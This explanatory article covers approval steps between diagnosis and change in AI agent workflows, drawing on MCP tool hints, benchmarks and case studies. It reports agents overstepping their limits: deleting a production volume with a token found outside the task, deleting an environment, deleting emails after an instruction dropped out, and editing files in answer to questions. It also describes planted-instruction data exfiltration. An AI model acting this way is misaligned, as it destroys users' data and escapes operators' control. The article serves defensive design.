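# Designing confirmation points between read and write steps in multi-step AI agent workflows

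## How an agent moves from diagnosis to a change

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools. It runs a search or a command, reads the result and picks the next step. Companies use agents to find out why software has failed, and the same agents can often repair it. A confirmation point is where the workflow pauses until someone authorised approves a stated action. It usually comes between the steps that only gather or analyse information and the steps that change a live system, so that an agent investigating a failure does not start repairing it without approval.

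Railway, a company that hosts web applications and databases, advertises an example of an agent moving from diagnosis to repair on its page for coding agents. A developer tells an agent that the "api" service has just crashed and asks why. The agent asks a tool named railway-agent, which reports that pg, a package JavaScript programs use to talk to PostgreSQL databases, is not installed. The agent then edits package.json to list pg as a package the running service needs, not just one used in development, redeploys the service, and sends the developer a reply that begins with "Fixed".

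The repair is good, and most developers would probably be glad of it, but this developer had only asked a question. In the advertised session, the agent reports the cause of the crash and the redeployment in the same message, so the developer has no chance to check the diagnosis before the agent makes the change. If the diagnosis had been wrong, the first sign would have been how the service behaved afterwards.

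### One loop for reading and writing

A language model on its own only produces text. To edit a file, it issues a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments (here the path of package.json and the new contents). Ordinary software called the agent runtime runs each call and returns the result to the model, which responds with another call or a final message. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call the runtime a "harness" and describe the cycle as perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. They say the harness determines what the model can reach and how it may act. Saraceno writes on Railway's blog that a coding agent uses a tool, looks at the result and picks its next move without checking with the user each time.

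The bare loop does not separate read calls from write calls. A call that fetches a log has the same form as one that redeploys a service, and the runtime treats them alike unless someone has added a rule. Railway, for example, offers both kinds of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Its remote server launched in April with seven tools (Railway, 2026), and its documentation now lists about sixty. The tool that lists a database's indexes is next to the one that drops an index, and the tool that lists backups is near the one that deletes them. A user can limit the agent to certain projects, but the same login allows both reads and writes.

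Some tools both diagnose problems and make changes. Anthropic's page on the Railway connector describes railway-agent as able to inspect services, diagnose failures and apply configuration changes. Railway therefore marks the tool as destructive, a hint that lets the user's client program ask for confirmation before running it. A client that follows the hint would ask even before the harmless question about the crash. The redeployment in the advertised session, however, goes through Railway's command line, where the hints on the MCP tools do not apply, so whether anyone has to approve it depends on the settings of the developer's own coding agent.

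Models also differ in how often they respond to a question by changing files. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model continue in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions and never requesting a change. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro built it and replied that it was fully feasible. In another, the user wanted a better way to handle software builds. Kimi K3 reasoned that "this is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", then edited a file.

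These counts probably overstate the danger. A person who checked ten sessions disagreed with the automated judge on three, each time because the edit touched only comments or documents. If that small sample is representative, only a little over half of the flagged cases were material. The model that simulated the user also generated the tool results, so no live system was at risk. Still, at a rate of a few per cent, a team whose agents answer hundreds of questions a week would see several unrequested changes in that time.

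The runtime strongly affects how often agents act on this tendency. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond the request, for example by deleting the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three products with permissive defaults did so in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before it continues, and its rate was 0.2 to 4.5%. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products. The products also differ in other ways, and the models are now several generations old, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of confirmation. But when the model is held constant, a sixfold or twentyfold gap is hard to attribute to the model.

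A read step gathers or analyses information and leaves the outside system unchanged. A write step changes something outside the agent, such as data, a running service, a message or a permission. In Railway's session, the diagnosis is a read step, and the edit and redeployment are write steps. A confirmation point would go just before the edit, where the operator (the person who approves or refuses the action and answers for the system it affects) would see the cause and the proposed remedy and could still say no. Railway also offers something close to this in its web dashboard, where the agent can investigate just as thoroughly but end by proposing a code fix and opening a pull request, the usual way for programmers to submit a change for review before it takes effect.

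### Four stages of automation

The idea of automating an investigation without automating the repair is older than language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. Information acquisition: collecting data, for instance from sensors or logs.
2. Information analysis: working out what the data mean, including what has gone wrong and what is likely to happen next.
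3. Decision selection: choosing among the possible responses.
4. Action implementation: carrying out the response.

Each of the four stages has its own scale of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. An aircraft's ground-proximity warning system, for example, collects altitude and terrain data, detects that the aircraft is in danger and announces the remedy, "pull up", but the pilot flies the manoeuvre. The first two stages are almost wholly automatic, and the last is manual.

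An agent that investigates faults can likewise read every log and test a dozen explanations without asking anyone, yet have no power to act on its conclusion. The reason to require approval only at the action stage is that errors during diagnosis do less harm. An agent that opens the wrong log, for example, wastes a few seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues include the automation's reliability and the severity of its consequences among the criteria for choosing a level of automation, and reading a log differs from deleting one on both.

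Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that models like this four-stage one may poorly describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that their predictions are often wrong in practice. The four stages are therefore safer to use for describing where a workflow should stop than for predicting how well people will perform once it does.

The third stage, choosing a remedy, is unusually hard to see from outside when the agent is a language model. The model makes the choice in its own text, perhaps in the middle of a paragraph about the cause, and the choice changes nothing by itself. It becomes an action only when the model issues a tool call and the runtime executes it. The last safe place to stop is after the model issues the call and before the runtime executes it.

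### A full disk

In a hypothetical incident, a payments service is failing because its database disk is 97% full. An agent receives the ticket, along with tools for reading the monitoring data and for administering the database and the service. The agent takes eight steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Stage | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the alerts | Information acquisition | Read |
| 2 | Queries the metrics | Information acquisition | Read |
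| 3 | Reads the logs | Information acquisition | Read |
| 4 | Lists the sizes of the database tables | Information acquisition | Read |
| 5 | Concludes that an old log table has filled the disk | Information analysis | Read |
| 6 | Deletes 40 million rows from that table | Action implementation | Write |
| 7 | Restarts the payments service | Action implementation | Write |
| 8 | Closes the ticket | Action implementation | Write |

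The table has no separate row for decision selection. At some point between steps 5 and 6, the agent decides, without using a tool, to delete the old rows rather than get a larger disk or move them to cheaper storage. Step 8 is also a write step, because the agent tells the rest of the team that the problem is over.

Suppose the diagnosis is wrong. The old log table is the largest in the database, but it has been that size for years, and something else filled the disk this week. If the workflow stops after step 5, the operator receives a mistaken report. The operator may notice that the table has not grown and send the agent back to look again. In that case, the mistake takes a few minutes of the operator's attention and payments fail for a few minutes longer, but the database is unchanged.

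If the workflow does not stop, it deletes the rows, and the team has to restore them from a backup, if a recent one exists. Until then, nobody can use those records. The restart may also have cut off payments in progress. The disk keeps filling because the real cause remains, and nobody is looking at it because the ticket is closed. Rolling a service back to an earlier version can undo the edit to package.json, but it does not restore deleted rows. On its page, Railway promises that every change can be undone because any earlier deployment is "one rollback away", which is not true of the deletion.

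### How often the diagnosis is wrong

Agents have become good at this kind of diagnosis, but they still make enough mistakes for the supposition to be plausible. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested automated diagnosis on 90 recorded failures of systems built from many small services. In the best run, the first answer named the faulty component in 88.9% of cases, leaving ten wrong. The budget did not cover the strongest models of that autumn, which may well do better. However, an agent can name the right component without knowing what is wrong with it. A weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, scored from 62 to 76% in three runs on the same cases with the same software, so a confident answer from a cheap model may depend a good deal on luck.

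Scores were lower in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which had agents diagnose and repair faults in a live test system, using one tool that could both observe the system and change it. With models from early 2026, agents correctly diagnosed between 38 and 73% of the faults and repaired between 40 and 78.5%, depending on the agent and the model. The best repair rate was higher than the best diagnosis rate, so some repairs worked even though the agent had not correctly diagnosed the fault.

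An agent can also find the right cause and choose the wrong remedy. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which faults keep arriving over a long run, includes a case where Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a third that a policy check rejected. The correct remedy was to roll the service back to its previous version, which the agent did only two minutes before the fault was due to end anyway. Step 6 of the disk incident could go wrong in the same way even if the log table were to blame. In PostgreSQL, for example, an ordinary delete keeps most of the freed space inside the table for later reuse instead of returning it to the disk. The delete also writes log records first, which take up more space on a disk with only 3% left. An operator's approval of the diagnosis therefore does not cover the remedy.

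Stopping for confirmation can also do harm by delaying recovery. In another run of *SRE-Marathon* with the same type of fault, a different agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered within another five minutes. Waiting fifteen minutes for an operator to answer would have made that incident much longer.

Let *p* be the share of incidents in which the agent would make a harmful change, *q* the share of those that the operator catches, *L* the loss from one such change and *c* the average loss from waiting for the operator. Stopping every time is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *p* is one in nine, the error rate of the best run by Bi and colleagues, and every wrong diagnosis leads to a harmful change, then *L* must exceed nine times *c* with a perfect operator, or eighteen times *c* with one who catches half of the errors.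 These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *q* for a payments team at three in the morning. But the loss from a harmful change to 40 million rows without a tested backup would easily exceed both thresholds, while the loss from restarting a service that is already failing might not reach either.

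## What happens when nothing stops the agent before a write

The disk incident is invented, but agents on real systems have also gone from a routine task to a deletion. Three cases became public between February and April 2026. In each, someone had reason to expect the agent to stop first.

### PocketOS: a token for domain names

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted while the data was still missing.

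The agent came across a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway keeps a database's files. To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that identifies a program to Railway much as a password identifies a person. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, but it worked for everything else in the account too. The agent sent a single request, and Railway took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the customers' live data.

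The backups that Railway stored with the volume were deleted along with it, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion, using a copy that Crane had not known about. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes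 company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in touch.

A delay could have prevented the deletion. Railway's web dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried them out at once. Railway has since given the API the same delay. A narrower token might also have helped. Crane complains that every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the broadest were the easiest to create. The narrower tokens he lists restrict the holder to a workspace, a project or an environment, not to an operation such as changing a domain name, so the agent might still have been able to delete the volume with a token for the production project.

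The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them (git tracks versions of code), and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the model composed it after the event. The quoted rule also did not strictly cover the case, because deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but he does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without asking.

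### Kiro: two accounts of one outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The published accounts give little detail about what the engineers wanted fixed or what Kiro found. The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

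Amazon rejects this version. It blames a misconfigured role (in AWS, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer enquired about it. The company also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, 2026).

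The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon disputes the blame and the scale, but does not deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Its argument about the role is sound but incomplete. An engineer who typed the same commands with the same permissions would have caused the same interruption, but the role only determined which actions were possible. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and a second engineer might have questioned that choice. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which would probably have helped whichever account is right.

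Neither account explains what happened to Kiro's own request for authorisation. If Kiro asks by default, then either the workflow stopped for an engineer, who misjudged the deletion and approved it, or someone had switched the request off and the workflow never stopped.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether this was a single event. Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) reported on internal Amazon documents that at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. The reference was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

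### Summer Yue's inbox: an instruction that dropped out

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

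Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the runtime replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue says her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and kill its processes.

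Reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. The explanation comes from Yue herself, who was not certain of it. She had earlier removed every line she could find in the agent's files that told it to be proactive, and she thought she might have missed one.

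Whichever explanation is right, the only safeguard against deletion was an instruction in the conversation. This risk was unnecessary, because an agent can suggest deletions with read-only access to the mailbox. Weeks of success on the test inbox were poor evidence that the instruction would hold, because that inbox was apparently never large enough to trigger compaction. Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before executing it. The saved rule may last longer than an instruction in the conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it.

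### How common it is

Incident reports can't show how often agents cause damage when nothing stops them before a write, because people usually write reports only after something goes wrong. Nobody writes one when an agent reads the logs, proposes a fix and waits, and few people write one when an unapproved change turns out well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security vendor's tally, lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, but without the total number of agent runs, we can't tell whether that is a high rate or a low one. The reports also don't show whether agents make these mistakes more often than engineers, who delete production databases too. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but outsiders don't have the data to check that.

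Even for known incidents, records can overstate the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, although Railway restored the data. Anyone estimating total losses from such entries would overstate the loss in this case.

Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill built a benchmark from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded what its user authorised (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026). For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the task, and which actions the user had not authorised. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to turn the 44 cases into 286 tasks.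 They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent runtimes, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The researchers left out access controls so that the agent could always take the unauthorised action, and made sure that it could also finish the task without doing so. A simulated user was available throughout but replied only when the agent asked a question. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, effort and runtime.

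Two results bear on whether a better model would remove the need for a stop. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or an urgent item next to the task (23.5% of runs), than when an attacker had planted text to mislead them (17.6%). One of the ordinary pressures is a collection so large that the agent forgets an early detail, much as Yue describes.

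The benchmark does not show how often agents exceed their authority in everyday work, because every task puts the agent under some pressure and originates in a case where an agent had already failed. It therefore does not support Zhang and colleagues' statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. Only 32 of the 286 tasks come from software development. The 19.2% violation rate also cannot be used as *p*, the share of incidents in which an agent would make a harmful change, because over a third of the violations occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm. The benchmark also undercounts overstepping, because the automated judge looked only for the actions on each task's list.

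In the benchmark, the agent consulted the simulated user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. Of those runs, 14.0% included an unauthorised action, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Asking may have helped, or the agents may have asked in runs where they were more careful anyway. The simulated user was also more reliable than a real one, because it was instructed to answer every message and refuse every unauthorised proposal. Even so, asking did not prevent every unauthorised action. The agent chose what to ask and when, and nothing in the sandbox forced it to respect the answer. With a confirmation point, the workflow decides what to ask and when, and enforces the answer.

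*SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same figure. Across four agents and five models, 19.51% of harmless coding tasks led to unauthorised extra actions. The agreement means little, because the scenarios were built to bring out this behaviour and could presumably have been made more or less likely to trigger it.

On n8n, an automation platform, users connect applications in a visual editor. For example, a workflow can send an incoming email to a language model and post the model's answer to Slack. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public n8n templates that include a language model. They followed the connections forward from each model step, for up to six steps, to see whether the output could reach an outside service such as email, messaging or a database, and what lay in between.

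| Path from the model to an outside service | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through rules or checks in the workflow | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Through a person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

In 68.32% of the templates, the model's output can reach an outside service directly or through automatic logic alone. Among templates where the output can reach an outside service at all, 3.9% include a person's approval. That figure is generous because Tang and colleagues classified a template as human-approved if any one of its paths included an approval. The automatic logic may also be minimal. For example, a step that only checks the format of the model's answer counts, even though a wrong answer can pass it.

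Tang and colleagues caution that a workflow's design does not show how it behaves when run. The file shows that two steps are connected, but not whether anyone ever ran them or what the model produced. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and a company may add an approval before using one. Some of the outside actions need no approval. For example, one template saves the model's email replies as drafts, which a person still has to send. The 68.32% is therefore not the share of workflows that run unsafely. The low share of approvals is more informative, since people often start from a template and may well keep its structure.

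### Four causes

The missing or failed stops in the three cases had different causes, and more than one applied in each.

| Cause | PocketOS | Kiro | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop existed | Railway's API deleted the volume at once | No second engineer had to approve, according to the Financial Times | OpenClaw could delete emails without approval |
| The stop was only an instruction to the model | The agent had written rules about destructive commands | Not reported | Yue told the agent to wait |
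| The credentials reached past the stop | A token for domain names could also delete volumes | The engineer's role was broader than expected | The agent had delete access for a task that needed only reading |
| The person had waived the stop | Unknown, since Cursor's settings are not public | Possible, since Kiro asks by default | No sign of it |

When a workflow has no stop before a write, as in the disk incident, the agent can proceed without bypassing anything. The remedy is to add a stop, and the n8n templates suggest that many designers have not yet done so.

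An instruction is harder to judge because it does affect what a model does. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. The agent never overstepped with the statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Telling an agent its limits is therefore worthwhile, but a team that tests only short sessions may conclude that it is enough. The instruction fails when the model misreads it, when it does not cover the case, or when it drops out of the model's context. If the ticket for the full disk said "ask before deleting anything", the agent might still read enough logs before step 6 to trigger compaction, which could drop the instruction.

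An agent that finds write credentials can bypass a working approval step. Suppose the payments team had put an approval step on the agent's database tool, but the agent found the database password in a configuration file and connected directly. The operator would never receive an approval request. Similarly, the dashboard's 48-hour delay at PocketOS never applied because the agent did not go through the dashboard. Agents can come across credentials during routine work. In one *SNARE* scenario, the user asks only for a data migration, and all four agents expose production credentials along the way. Better wording on the approval screen would not address this problem, but separate credentials for reading and writing would help, provided the agent cannot find the write credentials.

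A person can also turn off a confirmation point. The payments engineer might have chosen "always allow" for deletions a week earlier, while the agent was clearing out temporary files, and forgotten about it. At step 6, the agent would then delete the rows without asking. An investigator who saw only the deletion could easily recommend building a confirmation point, not knowing that one already existed. It would be more useful to find out why the engineer turned it off. If the agent had been asking too often, the engineer would probably turn off another approval request too.

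## Sorting actions into reads and writes

A team can avoid most needless approval requests by working out in advance which of the agent's tools can change something, and how bad the change could be. For the disk incident, that means going through the monitoring, database and service tools before any ticket arrives and asking four questions about each, in this order:

1. Does it change anything outside the agent? The question is about effects, so even a large bill counts as a change. If nothing changes, the tool is a read.
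2. Can someone undo the change, and how long do they have? A useful answer names a method and a deadline, such as "restore last night's backup, which we keep for a week".
3. How much can it affect? The answer should be the most that the tool and its credentials allow, even if the agent is unlikely to ask for that much.
4. Who else sees it? Some people may receive something that nobody can take back, such as an email. Others may notice a mistake early enough to reverse it.

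An unclassified tool counts as an irreversible write. If that is wrong, an operator spends a few seconds on a harmless request, whereas treating a destructive write as a read could destroy a database. A tool can also become unclassified again when it changes, because the new version may do more than the old one. According to the Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026), servers may change the tools they offer over time.

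The blogger petermccannstrain's *Tools Give Models Hands* proposes a similar test that scores every tool from 0 to 3 on scope, reversibility and observability (who outside the agent sees the action in time to act). Two reviewers using a fixed rubric should reach the same score, but a written answer such as "recoverable until Sunday evening" gives an operator more useful detail than a 1.

For the disk incident, the four questions give these results:

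| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the alerts | Read | The alerts stay as they were. Acknowledging one would be a write, because it could stop the alarm from reaching someone else. |
| 2. Queries the metrics | Read | The query returns numbers that the monitoring system already holds. |
| 3. Reads the logs | Read | The logs do not change, but they may contain customers' details, which then reach the company that runs the model. |
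| 4. Lists the table sizes | Read | This query changes nothing, although the same database tool can also delete. |
| 5. Concludes that the log table filled the disk | Read | The agent calls no tool. |
| 6. Deletes 40 million rows | Write, irreversible without a backup | Restoring the rows takes a recent backup that works. The loss affects everyone who uses the records, and they may not notice for weeks. |
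| 7. Restarts the payments service | Write, partly irreversible | The service should return within minutes, but payments cut off in progress may be lost. Customers see the failure. |
| 8. Closes the ticket | Write, reversible | Anyone can reopen it in seconds, provided someone realises that the problem is not over. |

Closing the ticket affects a single record and is the easiest of the three writes to undo, but it makes the other two harder to catch. The decision about which writes need a confirmation point is separate and also depends on how long the payments can wait.

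### When the tool's name is not enough

Steps 4 and 6 use the same tool, so a label on the tool cannot distinguish them. The Model Context Protocol specification has an example with the same problem, a tool called execute_sql whose query argument can contain any text. The software has to examine the query to find out whether it counts rows or deletes them.

Checking the first word of a query is not enough to tell whether it reads or writes. In PostgreSQL, a statement that begins with SELECT can call a function that deletes rows. EXPLAIN ANALYZE, which engineers use to find out why a query is slow, runs the query even if it is a deletion. Shell commands are even harder to classify because one line can start several programs, each with its own options. For instance, find lists files but deletes them if run with -delete. Even a dedicated command can have a misleading name. According to Railway's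 *Using Volumes*, "railway volume browse" opens a file browser in which the user can also edit, rename and delete files.

Splitting the tool in two is often simpler. The payments team could give the agent one database tool with a read-only login and a second tool for everything else. The database would then reject any deletion sent through the first tool, however the agent worded it.

A query can also do harm without changing any data. SELECT FOR UPDATE locks the rows it returns, so a payment that needs to change one of them has to wait. Some cloud data warehouses charge by the amount of data a query reads. On a disk that is 97% full, sorting the log table could use up the remaining space, because PostgreSQL writes large sorts to temporary files. Limits on a query's running time and temporary files keep most of these reads harmless. Without such limits, a free-form query tool should be classified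 as a write.

Reads can leak data, too. To fetch a web page, an agent sends out an address, which can include text that the agent has just read. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore recommends that client programs show users a tool's inputs before the call. The danger of a fetch depends on the agent's other tools. In a blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a calendar event, for example, and send the attacker private files. Logs often hold customers' details along with text that outsiders typed, so the agent in the disk incident may already have the first two. A web-fetching tool would supply the third, so if the team added one, it should treat each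 fetch as a write.

An action's class also depends on its target. Deleting a volume in a test environment may do no harm, but Abdelwahab points out that an API can treat production and staging alike, and the PocketOS agent guessed wrong about which one it was deleting from. The runtime should therefore look up the volume's environment instead of relying on the agent's description. Even in production, the effect of a command can change within the hour. Railway normally enlarges a volume while the service keeps running, but if the volume is completely full, Railway resizes it offline and restarts the service.

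Limits on single calls miss a large change that an agent makes in pieces. Suppose the payments team treats any deletion of fewer than 50,000 rows as minor. Database administrators often delete in batches to keep each transaction short, and an agent might sensibly do the same. It would delete the 40 million rows in 4,000 batches of 10,000, each of which would count as minor. The limit has to apply to the total number of rows the agent has deleted during the task.

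### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

A tool's author usually knows best what it does, and the Model Context Protocol lets authors attach hints for the client program. The protocol's reference page for programmers, *v2026_07_28*, gives the current wording. If readOnlyHint is true, the tool "does not modify its environment". The default is false. The destructiveHint field applies only to tools that are not read-only. If it is true, as it is by default, the tool "may perform destructive updates to its environment". If it is false, the tool makes only additive updates. Two more hints cover whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites.

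Under these defaults, a tool without hints counts as a destructive write. This is the cautious assumption, but a programmer can easily drop it by accident. The protocol's Python library stores a missing hint as None, which Python treats as false in a test. A client that only checks whether destructiveHint is true would therefore treat an unlabelled tool as non-destructive. More generally, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises that secure defaults depend on careful implementation.

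Unlabelled tools are common. Until May 2026, only one of the 18 tools on the protocol's example server for developers had hints, according to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), the change that labelled the rest. One of the 18 returns all of the server's environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords. It is labelled read-only, which is correct by the protocol's definition, but an agent that calls such a tool on a real server might obtain credentials that let it write.

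The destructive hint also does not separate irreversible changes from reversible ones. Sending an email only adds a message, but it can't be undone. In the disk incident, the agent could have asked for a larger disk instead of deleting rows. That change is also additive, and it is permanent on Railway because volumes can't shrink. But it only leads to a higher bill, so a team should not rank actions by reversibility alone.

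Each hint applies to a whole tool, so a SQL tool has the same label for every query. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals to change the hints, and whether software should determine some hints when the agent calls the tool.

The protocol does not guarantee that a hint is true. The operator of a malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools will run it without asking. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were first under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. The Model Context Protocol maintainers answer that each client should decide how much weight to give a hint, based on what it knows about the server.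 They write that, in practice, most clients trust a server once the user has installed it.

A hint from an unknown server should be able to make the client stricter but never more lenient, especially when the tool can reach a payments database. If the server labels a tool destructive and the label is wrong, the worst result is an unnecessary approval request. If it labels a tool read-only, the client should ask for approval anyway. Honest authors can also mislabel tools by mistake, so a team should test a tool from a trusted server before letting it run without approval.

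### ActionGuard's middle class

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, handle files and run code. Before an agent acts, a component called ActionGuard checks the label that the developer has given to that type of action. There are three labels:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the user has to approve the action.
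- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page: the action runs at once.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model acting as a judge decides whether to ask the user.

The middle label is needed because a click may open a menu or buy something. The judge receives the proposed action and the session history, and checks whether the action could affect anyone's safety or security, be hard or impossible to undo, affect data integrity, privacy or system state, or significantly affect other people. If any answer is yes or uncertain, the user has to approve the action.

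The same arrangement would suit the SQL tool in the disk incident. The judge's decision would not depend on whether the log table had really filled the disk, since deleting 40 million rows is hard to undo either way. But the judge is a language model and can misread a complicated query. The other two labels also depend on the developer. An action labelled "never irreversible" does not reach the judge, so ActionGuard would not correct a wrong label.

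Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attack scenarios, and none succeeded with the default settings. This is weak evidence that ActionGuard sorts actions well, because the agents also worked in isolated containers without the user's credentials. In one scenario, the agent printed all the environment variables as instructed, and the isolation kept secret keys out of the output. The tests also date from spring 2025, and the agents' models are now several generations old.

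The user study is more useful for deciding how many classes to have. Six participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart because they considered the risk low, but participants did want to approve payments. Both actions are writes, so a scheme with only two classes would treat them alike, even though a shopper can empty a cart in seconds.

### Making an action reversible

On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer found two volumes attached to the same database, tried to remove the spare one through the API, and deleted the production data instead. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the customer had made it through the API; the same deletion would have been reversible if made in the dashboard.

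According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, the company extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API so that a runaway script or an overeager agent could not destroy data with one request. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains how the delay works in the dashboard. Railway records when the deletion is due, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours. If someone cancels in that time, it restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. Extending the delay to the API made an irreversible call reversible without changing the agent or the model.

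The new class applies only under certain conditions, which a team should check for the exact call its agent can make. In the code Abdelwahab describes, deletion is immediate if the delay setting is off or the request lacks certain details. Wiping a volume is a separate operation from deleting it, and Railway's PostgreSQL guide warns that wiping destroys all of the volume's backups. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer had replaced a production volume, and support offered the 48-hour recovery only if the customer had deleted the old volume rather than wiped it.

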